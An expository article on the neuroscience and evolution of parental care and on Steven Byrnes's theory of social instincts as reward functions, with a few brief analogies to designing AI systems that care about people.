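All three teams compared brain changes with mothers' answers to questionnaires about their bond with their infants. Hoekzema's group used the Maternal Postnatal Attachment Scale. Despite its name, the scale measures a mother's feelings for her child, which are part of caregiving rather than attachment.

| Study | What went with a stronger bond |
|---|---|
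| *Pregnancy leads to long-lasting changes in human brain structure* | The pattern of grey-matter change across pregnancy |
| Hoekzema and colleagues | More coordinated activity in the default mode network; no link with grey matter |
| Spanish cohort, reported by AlphaGalileo | Greater recovery of grey matter after birth |

In the first study, the grey-matter change predicted the quality of the bond and the absence of hostility, but not the mother's pleasure in being with her baby. The two successful predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.42 and 0.45, so each accounted for about a fifth of the variation among the 24 mothers. The second study was larger and did not find this link. It instead linked bonding to the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active when a person has no particular task and is also involved in thinking about oneself and others. This link appeared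 late in the first year, not soon after birth.

The connection also seems to depend on which brain regions researchers measure and when. *Maternal brain alterations based on neurotransmitter and hormone receptor distributions* found that a better bond went with larger volume in parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes at 12 weeks, while lower hostility went with smaller volume in the hippocampus and amygdala at 24 weeks. With so many regions, dates and scales to compare, some correlations will appear by chance. The evidence that pregnancy changes the brain is strong, but the evidence that this change makes a mother more caring is still weak.

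In another part of the first study, mothers in the scanner looked at pictures of babies. Nearly 30% of the voxels that responded more to a mother's own baby than to other babies lay in tissue that had shrunk, about seven times as many as chance would predict. This is the best hint that the change is related to infants, but the same tissue also helps people understand adults.

### Fathers

The first study also scanned the babies' fathers before and after the pregnancy and found no change in grey matter. Paternina-Die and colleagues later reanalysed the scans of 20 fathers and 17 childless men with different methods and found that the fathers had lost volume and thickness in the precuneus, a region near the back of the midline. Fathers who lost more responded more strongly to pictures of their own baby. This finding deserves some caution because the first analysis found no change, and each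 new method adds another chance of a false positive.

Daneshnia, Losse and colleagues (2026), in *The paternal brain*, scanned 25 fathers six times in the 24 weeks after birth. Grey matter shrank most in the first six weeks, and some frontal and cerebellar areas grew from the twelfth week onwards. The study had no scans from before the birth and no childless men for comparison, so lost sleep could explain some of these changes. Earlier results conflict. Daneshnia and colleagues cite a study of 16 fathers in which the hypothalamus and amygdala grew, and two studies of about 40 fathers each in which the cortex shrank and the deep structures did not change.

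Fathers tend to have less testosterone and more prolactin than other men, and those who spend more time with their children each day have less testosterone. Lower testosterone might make a man more attentive, or looking after a child might lower it. However, *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period* describes a study in which fathers with higher testosterone after playing with their infant responded more strongly to videos of that infant in the left caudate, a region deep in the brain.

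### Carers who did not give birth

In most families with a mother and a father, the mother provides more of the care, so it is hard to separate the effect of sex from that of caregiving experience. To address this, Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014), in *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, included gay couples raising an infant without a mother. The 89 participants were all first-time parents, and the other groups were mothers who were primary carers and heterosexual fathers who were secondary carers. According to NEJM Journal Watch, one man in each gay couple was the biological father, through surrogacy, and the other had adopted the child.

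When the parents watched videos of themselves with their infant, the mothers responded more in regions that process emotion, such as the amygdala, and the secondary-carer fathers responded more in cortical regions that help people understand others. In the gay fathers, the amygdala responded as strongly as it did in the mothers, and the superior temporal sulcus, one of those cortical regions, responded as strongly as it did in the other fathers. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time looking after the infant had stronger coordination between these two regions.

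*Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role* (Giannotti, Gemignani and colleagues, 2022) notes that the biological and adoptive fathers did not differ in behaviour, oxytocin or brain response. The Independent quotes Ruth Feldman, one of the researchers, as saying that fathers "need daily caregiving activities to ignite that mothering network". This may be right, but the study did not test it, and men who go to the trouble of surrogacy and adoption may have been unusually responsive to infants from the start.

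Rigo and colleagues studied 21 biological and non-biological mothers in female couples. In those who did more of the childcare, the putamen, a region involved in movement and motivation, responded more strongly to infant laughter but no more strongly to crying. The correlation with laughter was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and the team estimated the study's statistical power at under 10%.

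The 20 female partners in the Spanish cohort provide the most direct test of what pregnancy adds. They became mothers without being pregnant, and their grey matter did not fall and recover as it did in the women who carried the child. So the large change comes from pregnancy, although an effect as small as the one in fathers could easily go undetected in a group of 20. Caregiving alone may cause smaller structural changes, and it probably changes how the brain responds to infants. To confirm this, researchers would have to randomly assign adults to care for a baby, as they assign virgin rats to live with pups.

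### The baby schema

Adults are also drawn to infants they have never met. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features make adults find a young creature appealing and want to look after it. This *baby schema* includes a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, round cheeks, and a small nose and mouth.

Melanie Glocker and her colleagues tested the idea in 2009 by altering photographs of real infants to strengthen or weaken these features, for example by making the face rounder or narrower. The 122 students who rated the pictures found the infants with the stronger schema cuter and said they felt more inclined to look after them. The team also showed such faces to 16 childless women in a scanner, and the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, responded more as the schema became stronger. Because the experimenters changed the faces themselves, they could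 conclude that the features caused the difference. Most imaging studies of parents do not allow such causal conclusions. Glocker's team did not test whether the features affected how people actually cared for infants.

Puppies and kittens also have babylike proportions, and the makers of dolls and cartoon characters exaggerate them. Dolls appeal to people even though they cannot benefit from care, so the appeal depends on appearance. An AI that relied on such cues would be easy to fool and might overlook an adult in serious trouble.

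Parents respond to more than cuteness in their own child. Newsome, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *My Baby Versus the World*, showed 32 new fathers videos of their own infant, an unfamiliar infant and their pregnant partner, to separate responses to an infant's face from responses to a familiar person. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes a comparison of this kind in which several brain regions responded more to the father's own infant than to an unfamiliar one, but only the precuneus responded differently to the infant and the partner. Much of the apparent parental response in brain scans may therefore be a response to a loved one, rather than specifically to one's child.

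### When care is weak or fails

People with the same basic circuits differ widely as parents. Paternina-Die and colleagues note that human fathers range from entirely absent to the primary carer, and that culture and history affect how much care they provide. Even willing fathers may become less alike over time. Among the 25 men in Daneshnia and colleagues' study, the average bonding score barely changed between the third and the twenty-fourth week, from 83.7 to 82.7, but the standard deviation rose from 7.2 to 9.9.

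More than one mother in ten becomes depressed after giving birth. Depressed mothers tend to respond less to their infants, though many care for their children well. In Hoekzema and colleagues' second study, mothers whose default mode network had changed less were more likely to develop feelings of rejection and anger towards the infant over the following months. *White matter microstructure organization across the transition to fatherhood* found that changes in fathers' long-distance brain connections correlated with depression after the birth but not with stress. Neither result shows whether the brain difference contributed to the problem or whether both had the same cause.

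A weak brain response to a crying infant is not necessarily a sign of poor care. In 2014 Sohye Kim and her colleagues found that mothers with unresolved trauma had a blunted amygdala response to their own infant's distress. But Rigo and colleagues cite studies in which more sensitive mothers had a smaller amygdala response to infants' distress. A parent who is less alarmed by crying may be better able to deal with it.

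Practice with a particular child can improve a parent's care, but lifting the parent's mood may not be enough. In a 2007 trial by Forman and colleagues, psychotherapy for depressed mothers eased the stress of parenting but did not make them more responsive to their infants. Therapy that included the toddler, as in the trial by Toth's group, had better results. A 2003 meta-analysis by Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues found that programmes for parents improved parents' sensitivity by about a third of a standard deviation and children's attachment security by about a fifth. Shorter programmes that focused on the parent's behaviour did better than long, broad ones.

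### Learned and uneven care

The adoptive fathers are an encouraging example for anyone who wants an AI to care about people. Without a pregnancy or a genetic tie to the child, they were indistinguishable from the biological fathers on every measure Abraham and colleagues took. An AI would not need a substitute for kinship either. But these men already wanted a child, and they had inborn social drives and decades of human company. Experience could extend their existing capacity to care, but this does not show that it could create one in a system that started with nothing similar.

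Human caregiving circuits produce both devoted and neglectful parents, and the same parent can be patient in the morning and harsh after a sleepless night. Engineers who copied these circuits faithfully should expect similar variation unless they also controlled its causes, and researchers know only some of these. Unlike nature, engineers can test one system thoroughly and then duplicate it, but every duplicate would share its undiscovered faults and might fail under the same conditions.

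## Evolutionary theory and field studies of when parents give or withhold care

Evolutionary theory predicts much of the unevenness in parental care, because a parent that gave all it could to every infant would leave fewer descendants than one that kept some resources for later young.

### Hamilton's rule

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours costly help. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, imagined a gene that makes its carrier help others at its own expense. The gene spreads if the relatives who benefit pass on enough extra copies of it to make up for the copies the helper loses. In its usual form, the rule is that selection favours help when

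r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is the chance that the recipient carries the same gene through shared descent. It is ½ for a child or full sibling and ¼ for a half-sibling or grandchild.

If a bird gives up one chick of her own and this lets her full sister raise three more, r × b is ½ × 3 = 1.5. That exceeds the cost of 1, so a gene for this kind of help spreads. If she helps a half-sister instead, r × b is only ¼ × 3 = 0.75, and the gene declines. In Hamilton's example, an animal following the rule would give its life only to save more than two brothers.

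By this measure a full sibling is as close as a child, and Hamilton (1964) thought the tie between parent and offspring was special only for its closeness and "a certain fundamental asymmetry". An adult can often save an infant's life with a modest sacrifice, whereas a newborn can do almost nothing for its parent. Help for neighbours regardless of kinship is much harder to explain this way. Hamilton expected it only where the risk was very slight and the average neighbour was not too distantly related.

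Testing the rule in the wild is difficult. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, studied small birds that often help at a relative's nest after their own has failed. Helpers were less likely to survive, but the benefit to their relatives was large enough to satisfy the rule. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* objects that such studies usually start with a behaviour that already exists, estimate r, b and c, and check the inequality, which is not a strict test. Researchers have more control over artificial evolution. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that the rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve in a population of robots, even though the robots' genes interacted in ways the simple theory ignores.

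Researchers also dispute how much the rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the rule's most general version covers every case of natural selection, including cases where r is zero. A formula that general can't be refuted, but it doesn't identify what caused a particular behaviour to evolve. The simple version still shows why a parent and its infant can disagree.

### Why infants demand more than parents give

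In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers applied Hamilton's reasoning to the family. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does that improves one offspring's chance of survival but leaves the parent less able to invest in others. *Troubled sleep*, by the evolutionary biologist David Haig, explains the model in terms of genes.

Let B be the benefit of one more feed to an infant, and C the resulting loss to the parent's other offspring, including those not yet born. A gene in the parent has a half chance of being in each offspring, so it gains ½B and loses ½C, a net gain only while B is greater than C. A gene in the infant gains all of B but has only a half chance of being in each full sibling, so it loses ½C and has a net gain until C reaches twice B.

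The conflict is clearest at weaning. As an infant grows, it benefits less from milk, and continued nursing does more to delay the next birth. The figures below are invented to show the three stages.

| Benefit to infant (B) | Cost to siblings (C) | Parent's net gain (½B − ½C) | Infant's net gain (B − ½C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | +1.5 | +4.5 | Both favour the feed |
| 3 | 4 | −0.5 | +1 | The infant demands it, the parent refuses |
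| 1 | 5 | −2 | −1.5 | Both favour stopping |

If the mother's later young will have a different father, they are only half-siblings to the infant, so the infant benefits from further care until the later young lose four times what it gains.

A parent cannot feel its infant's hunger, so it has to rely on signals such as begging. An infant that exaggerates gets more food, but if all infants exaggerate, parents do better to ignore begging. Bird species differ in how closely begging tracks real need. *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* found that begging was less honest in species whose pairs often split up, perhaps because the chicks of such pairs have less food to compete for.

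Trivers's logic is sound if its assumptions hold, but the field evidence is thinner than the theory's fame suggests. *Selfish mothers indeed!* found that free-ranging dog mothers compete with their pups for more of the available food as the pups grow older. However, *Mothers Do Not Show Increased Offspring Avoidance and Elevated Corticosterone Levels* tested rats at weaning for two expected signs of conflict, avoidance of the pups and a rise in stress hormone, and found neither. *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment* found only weak evidence of conflict in earwigs once the young had hatched and begun to solicit food, which is the situation theorists usually model. *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care* points out that even where researchers have found a conflict, they usually don't know whether the outcome is closer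 to the parent's optimum or the infant's, because both are hard to measure.

### Abandonment and brood reduction

A parent may also stop providing care altogether. In mammals, fathers can usually leave with less harm to the infant, since only the mother has milk, but mothers abandon infants too. *Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates* (Albert, Schiel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 years of reports on wild and captive primates and counted 42 cases in which a female stopped caring for an infant and it died of hunger, thirst or cold. Some of these females may have been inexperienced or disturbed, so the count does not show how often abandonment benefits the mother. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers' commitment to a newborn has also depended on their circumstances, especially how much help they could expect.

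Some birds lay more eggs than they can usually raise. In certain eagles and boobies, the older chick pecks the younger one to death, often while a parent stands by. State of the Planet's *Evolution Battles* explains that selection can favour parents who allow this when there isn't enough food for both.

Suppose that in a poor year each chick has a 30% chance of surviving if both are fed, while a chick on its own has an 80% chance. The parent can expect 0.6 survivors from two chicks and 0.8 from one, so it gains by letting the younger die. In a better year, each of two chicks has a 50% chance and a lone chick still has an 80% chance, so the parent can expect 1.0 survivors from two and does best to keep both. But for the older chick, its sibling's survival is worth half as much as its own, so its expected total is 0.75 if it spares its sibling and 0.8 if it kills it. The older chick therefore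 still gains by killing, while the parent would now gain by intervening.

### Infanticide by males

In the 1970s Hrdy studied Hanuman langurs at Abu in India. These monkeys often live in troops of several females and one breeding male, and bachelor males regularly tried to drive out the resident male. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* reports that when one succeeded, the troop's nursing infants soon disappeared, and that a few times Hrdy or a local informant saw the new male kill one. A nursing mother is usually infertile, so Hrdy proposed that a male who killed an infant unlikely to be his own could make its mother fertile again sooner and father her next infant before a rival displaced him.

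Forty years later, Lukas and Huchard tested this idea on 260 mammal species in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*. They counted a species as free of infanticide only if observers had watched its females and young for more than three breeding seasons. Males killed infants in 119 species, or 46%. Huchard told GMA Network that the figure for all mammals was probably about 25%. The sample included 90 primate species, many of which live in the kind of group where infanticide is common.

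Killing an infant gains a male little if its mother won't breed again until the next season anyway. As Hrdy's explanation predicts, infanticide occurred in 76% of species that did not breed on a yearly cycle, compared with 28% of those that did. It also varied with how the animals lived:

| Social system | Species studied | Share with infanticide by males |
|---|---|---|
| Stable groups of both sexes | 112 | 66% |
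| Solitary | 78 | 40% |
| Female-only groups | 31 | 23% |
| Pairs | 39 | 18% |

In species where males killed infants, the top male typically fathered 67% of the young, compared with 35% in other species, though the 35% figure comes from only five species. He also lost his position sooner, after about two birth intervals instead of four.

Females in some species reduce the risk of infanticide by mating with many males, so that none can be sure an infant is not his. Lukas and Huchard used testis size as a measure of how much females mate with multiple males, because males produce more sperm when they have to compete with other males' sperm. Testes grew larger after infanticide evolved in a lineage, and where they became very large, infanticide tended to disappear.

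### Infanticide by females

Female mammals also kill infants. Lukas and Huchard's *The evolution of infanticide by females in mammals* (2019) found this in 89 of 289 species, according to *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog (Canis familiaris)*. The Max Planck Society's *Infanticide by mammalian mothers* (2019) summarises how the killing could benefit the killer's own young. In territorial species, killing a neighbour's infant may drive the neighbour away and free a burrow. On crowded breeding grounds, it prevents other infants from stealing milk. Where group members share the care of young, it leaves more help for the killer's offspring, and in stable groups it removes future rivals for status.

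Living with relatives did not make females less likely to kill. Several records describe grandmothers killing their grandchildren, which can be consistent with Hamilton's rule. A grandmother's relatedness to her grandchild is ¼ and to her own infant ½. If the grandchild would otherwise have survived, its death counts as a loss of ¼ of a life under Hamilton's rule, so selection would favor the killing if it raised her own infant's chance of survival by more than 50 percentage points. That is a large increase, but it could happen when food or helpers are scarce.

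It is unclear which sex kills more infants. In the reports that Albert and colleagues reviewed, researchers used the word "infanticide" for 135 males and only 53 females. They usually called lethal acts by females "abuse", "neglect" or "kidnapping". When the team counted all of these as infanticide, the difference disappeared, with 137 females and slightly over 130 males. The broader definition corrects an inconsistency, since females had bitten or crushed infants in cases recorded as abuse. But it also combines attacks with failures of care, which probably have different causes in the brain.

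A female's treatment of pups also depends on her reproductive state. *Killing behaviors in rodents* reports that pregnant meadow voles often killed unfamiliar pups, while nursing ones almost never did. Hunger can shift the neural balance between care and attack within hours. Three hours without food made more than half of virgin mice attack pups.

### Cuckoos, adoption and helpers

Parents that withhold care from their own young can still give it to young that aren't theirs. A common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick pushes out the host's eggs or chicks, and the hosts then feed it until it is several times their own size.

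A cuckoo chick uses sound to make up for being alone in the nest, since one large chick should be a weaker stimulus than a whole brood of open mouths. In 1998 Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported that the cuckoo's rapid begging call resembles that of a whole brood of reed warblers. When they put a single blackbird or thrush chick, similar in size to a cuckoo chick, in a reed warbler nest, the hosts brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When they played cuckoo calls beside the same chick, the hosts brought as much as they would for a cuckoo.

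Many cuckoo hosts learn to recognise their own eggs and throw out odd ones, so their failure to reject a much larger cuckoo chick is puzzling. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise chicks is too risky. If a young pair learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, the pair would accept cuckoos and reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. A pair that feeds any chick in its nest loses only one season to a cuckoo, whereas one that learns from the wrong chick could lose every later season. A few hosts, however, such as the superb fairy-wren, do abandon some cuckoo chicks.

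Mammals sometimes adopt infants that are not theirs. Albert and colleagues mention female primates that adopted infants of other species, and suggest that infantile features can trigger care across species. The same attraction can lead to an infant's death, and they counted two infants that died because a young or inexperienced female took them from their mothers and carried them without being able to feed them.

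Adoption can also be selective. Gorrell and colleagues (2010) found only five adoptions in nearly two decades of observing wild red squirrels in Canada, and every adopted orphan was a close relative of the female that took it in. Each adoption satisfied Hamilton's rule. Red squirrels live alone on separate territories, so a female has fewer chances to adopt by mistake than a monkey surrounded by other females' infants.

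Alloparenting is common in mammals, but much of it is occasional. Jamieson and Kohl estimate that 10–20% of mammals are cooperative breeders, in which group members routinely share the care. Some helpers are past breeding age. Killer whale grandmothers improve the survival of their grandoffspring, and an Asian elephant calf is more likely to survive if its grandmother is present.

### Did helping others grow out of caring for young?

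If a cuckoo chick or another species' infant can trigger care, an adult in trouble might too. The psychologist Stephanie Preston has developed this idea furthest, most recently in *The Altruistic Urge* (2022). She proposes that the impulse to rush to help a stranger comes from the system that makes a mother rat retrieve a pup. The impulse should therefore be strongest when the victim is helpless, visibly distressed, and in immediate need of help that the observer knows how to give.

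The philosopher Patricia Churchland argues in *Braintrust* (2011) that mammalian evolution extended the brain's concern for its own body to offspring, and then to mates, kin and friends, and that human morality rests on these attachments. Hrdy argues in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that human infants depended on several carers, so infants who were better at reading and engaging other people received more care. In her account, this made our ancestors unusually attentive to one another's feelings.

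Reciprocity is a different explanation for helping. Trivers argued in 1971 that selection can favour helping a non-relative who is likely to return the favour later. This requires animals to meet repeatedly and to stop helping those who never reciprocate, but it does not require mechanisms for parental care. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* notes that receiving help can make an animal more likely to help its benefactor or others. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, cite a more sceptical view that rodents that free or groom a distressed companion may just want the alarming signals to stop, rather than want to help it.

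The best direct evidence for a parental origin comes from a 2026 mouse study by Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues, described in UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, and general sociability did not explain the link. Stressed adults activated neurons in the MPOA, the hub of parental care. When the team silenced the neurons that had been active around pups, the mice comforted adults less. A pathway from the MPOA to the dopamine system could increase or decrease both behaviours.

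So the two behaviours share some neurons that matter for both, but other circuits also contribute. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, found that mice's grooming of cagemates in pain depended on vasopressin released in the amygdala, which has neurons that project to the same dopamine region. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* likewise treats helping as the product of several motives, including relief from tension, pleasure in company and satisfaction in helping, whose circuits only partly overlap.

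Comparing species is a better way to find out which behaviour came first, because shared neurons in a living mouse do not reveal the order. In 2014 Judith Burkart and colleagues gave 15 primate species, including humans, a task in which one animal could deliver food to its group without getting any itself. The best predictor of how often a species did so was how much care its infants received from individuals other than the mother. This fits Hrdy's account particularly well, since maternal care is universal among primates and could not explain the difference by itself.

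Reciprocity may still explain why helping lasted. Parental circuits could have supplied the motive to relieve distress, while selection for reciprocity could have limited whom animals helped. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* reports that rodents prefer to help individuals they have ties with, so their helping is selective even when it extends beyond the family.

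### What a copy of parental love should leave out

Natural parental love is selective and open to bargaining, and parents are fairly easy to deceive. Selectivity is the trait that someone building an AI on this model could change most directly. The coupling weight in Yoshida and Man's simulations plays the same role as r in Hamilton's rule, and their value of 0.5 happens to be the relatedness of parent and child. A programmer can give every person the same weight, which natural selection cannot do. Evolution can also favor abandoning an infant that needs a lot of care, because the parent can breed again. That reason doesn't apply to an AI, unless AI systems come to compete to be copied.

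Bargaining is harder to remove, and some of it may be worth keeping. An AI that serves many people is like a parent with many offspring. If one user would gain 3 units from its attention and the others would lose 4, an AI that counts everyone equally should refuse, however hard that user presses. Users may press harder than infants do, because an infant shares genes with its siblings and stops gaining once they lose twice as much as it benefits, while a user who cares nothing for the other users has no such limit.

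An AI that could not refuse would spend most of its effort on whoever displayed need most convincingly, as reed warblers do with a cuckoo chick. But a strict test of need would turn away some people in real trouble. An AI that learned its test from its first users could also repeat the error Lotem described. If those users were unrepresentative or manipulative, it might learn the wrong idea of who needs help and apply it to all later users.

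## Theories of how an inborn social drive could work as a reward function

Reed warblers roughly follow the rule "feed whatever opens its mouth in the nest", and genes can build a brain that does this. Human parents also react to events that none of their ancestors encountered. A text message from a daughter who has failed an exam can upset a parent at once, even though it contains no cry, face or smell. If parental feeling comes from an inborn reward function, something has to connect that function to the message's meaning. Steven Byrnes has a detailed proposal for how the brain might do this.

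### Predictors between learning and steering

In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem starts out nearly blank and builds a model of the world from experience, while the steering subsystem supplies rewards and reflexes according to inborn rules. The steering subsystem also has its own senses. Asterisk gives the example of the superior colliculus, a mostly inborn visual area in the midbrain that responds to movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

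Groups of cells that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors link the two subsystems. Each group learns to predict one steering signal from the current activity of the cortex. A fear of spiders could develop like this:

1. A spider scuttles across the floor. An inborn detector in the midbrain responds to the movement, and the heart races.
2. The predictor for a racing heart strengthens its connections from the cortical cells that were active at that moment, including those that represent the spider.
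3. Later, someone says that there is a spider behind the sofa. The words activate some of the same cortical cells, and the predictor itself sets off the racing heart.

The steering subsystem receives only a prediction of one of its own reactions. Its inborn rules can use that prediction even though the subsystem never acquires the concept of a spider.

These forecasts matter because they can produce real rewards and punishments. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, an animal would soon learn to solve the problem by closing its eyes. *Social drives 1* argues that the brain avoids this because believing that a spider is nearby stays unpleasant even with the eyes closed. Likewise, a parent who has walked out of earshot of a crying baby can stay uneasy.

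Some evidence supports the general design. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory needs a lot of inborn detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the remembered song of a tutor, so a brain can generate reward by comparing something with what it has learned. These findings make it plausible that brains use many specialised teaching signals, but none of them identifies a circuit for compassion.

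### The symbol grounding problem

Genes can connect the ear to the hypothalamus, but they cannot connect the hypothalamus to the cortical cells that will come to represent "my child is unhappy", because those cells acquire that meaning only through experience and differ from one brain to the next. Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, because the cortex contains learned symbols whose meanings are not built into the steering subsystem.

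Learning does not fully explain how the brain makes the connection, because a predictor needs a signal that shows when its predictions were right. The midbrain detector provides that signal for spiders, and an inborn response to the sound of crying could provide it for a baby in the same room. There is no such signal for a grown daughter's disappointment, which she may be hiding.

### Imprinting as a simple case

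A newly hatched gosling faces an easier version of the problem. It needs to follow its mother, but its genes cannot contain a picture of her. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) suggests how a brain could solve this using three parts.

One theory of how a gosling attaches to its mother has three parts. The first is a crude inborn detector in the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, which responds to anything roughly like a mother. The second is a learning window between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, when each response from the detector trains a "mommy" predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. After that, the training stops permanently. The third is a reward for being near the learned target and looking at it. Because the predictor also responds when the gosling anticipates reaching its mother, the bird can plan a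 route to her as well as react to the sight of her.

The detector is so unselective that goslings have imprinted on boots and boxes. This seldom matters in nature, because the first large moving thing a gosling sees is almost always its mother. Imprinting ends after an early period, which keeps the gosling from later attaching to a fox but also makes any early mistake permanent. Lotem saw the same danger in cuckoo hosts learning what their chicks look like.

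Byrnes offers this as an exercise in thinking about the algorithm and says he has not read enough of the research on imprinting to know whether it is correct. But it shows that inborn rules can come to target a learned concept. Compassion is harder to explain because its target is someone else's feeling, which no detector in the midbrain can pick up.

### A proposal for compassion

Byrnes's solution is that the brain uses its knowledge of its own feelings in place of knowledge of other people's. He proposed it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first posted in 2024 and available as a revised preprint since May 2026.

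Byrnes's proposal begins with inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and gentle touch. Together they switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that effectively means "I am thinking of another person". A predictor extends the signal to people who are absent, as the spider predictor did for spiders out of sight. Byrnes does not know where the signal is, but his first guess is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, the region that contains the hub of parental care.

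A second predictor learns which patterns of cortical activity accompany displeasure. It learns only from the observer's own displeasure, and only while the observer is paying attention to their own body. When the "other person" signal comes on, that attention lapses for a fraction of a second. The part of the cortex that represents feelings no longer has to match the observer's bodily state, so it settles on whatever feeling fits the person in view. If that person looks miserable, the displeasure predictor responds. Inborn circuits can then use this response, together with the "other person" signal, as a sign that someone else is unhappy.

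Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It is quick and involuntary, and it need not be kind, since envy and gloating also depend on noticing how someone else feels. It also has to be distinguished from one's own reaction to the same person. An employee with a bullying boss grows tense when the boss approaches, and one predictor learns to predict that tension from the sight of her. The predictor trained on the employee's own body responds instead to signs that the boss herself is tense.

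The last step turns the other person's feeling into a reward. Byrnes draws it as a circuit, but a simplified equation captures the idea:

reward = friend–enemy setting × arousal × how pleased the other person seems

The friend–enemy setting is positive for people one regards as being on the same side and negative for enemies. Arousal is the brief jolt of alertness a person triggers, and it tracks how much seems to be at stake with them. The reward is the other person's pleasure multiplied by the setting and the arousal. Suppose a friend is in distress, with pleasure at −4, a setting of +1 and arousal of 2. The reward is −8, and comforting the friend removes the punishment. If the same person were an enemy, with a setting of −1, their distress would produce a reward of +8. In Yoshida and Man's terms, the setting times the arousal is a coupling weight that changes from moment to moment and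 can turn negative.

Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors and feels fairly good about the transient simulations, but he describes the specific circuits for compassion and spite as speculative and oversimplified at best. Nobody has identified the cells that hold the friend–enemy setting. He also concedes that experiments in which rats free or feed one another can be explained more simply, because a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

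### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In 2025, Byrnes divided the output of this circuit into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person counts as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to be pleased with you |
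| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

In his view, the desire for approval doesn't need a separate circuit. The same circuit is most active during strong arousal, such as the jolt you get from eye contact or from someone calling your name, and at such moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. Any pleasure you detect in them is then usually about you, so you learn to want people to be pleased with you in particular.

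Sympathy Reward should make people want their friends to be well, including friends who are far away, and feel relief when a friend's suffering stops. Byrnes notes that people who help often feel better than they did before the trouble began. Sympathy alone would only return them to their earlier mood, so he attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward, since other people admire those who help.

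Approval Reward would lead people to seek credit, avoid blame, care about their standing and follow the norms of those they admire. It can also lead them to flatter and lie. It would explain why thirteen-year-olds often copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Because thoughts alone can trigger the reward, people should also feel a little of it when they imagine how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes thinks this feeling is pride, and that most people imagine themselves this way many times a day.

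Punishing people who break norms is harder to explain. One reader objected that scolding a liar wins approval only if everybody already takes scolding as a sign of honesty, so some other motive must have started it. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at those who make life worse for them, and that observers learn to read that anger as a sign of what the angry person values. People can win approval by showing anger only after observers have learned this.

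### How sympathy switches off or reverses

Each term in the equation gives sympathy a way to fail. *Social drives 1* lists five:

- You may not think about the sufferer at all.
- You may think about them without the "other person" signal coming on, for example because you see them as a kind of machine or look only at their injuries.
- You may regard them as an enemy, which makes their pain welcome.
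- They may seem unimportant, so that arousal is low and the response weak.
- You may believe that they are fine when they are not.

In Byrnes's account of Sympathy Reward, someone else's suffering is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to end the unpleasantness. A person can also look away, or decide that the victim deserved it or doesn't feel much. The drive therefore rewards excuses for withholding compassion as well as compassion itself. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking at a suffering friend than that they look away. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, and that love and other social drives also contribute.

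Sympathy can also go wrong in the other direction. A teddy bear can set it off, and a good actor can exploit it by faking distress, much as a cuckoo chick does with its call. Strong sympathy for one person can lead to unfairness towards others, or to easing someone's pain today in a way that leaves them worse off next year. On its own, Sympathy Reward would even favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against their wishes. Byrnes thinks people mostly refrain because Approval Reward discourages it.

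### Empathy without a special mechanism

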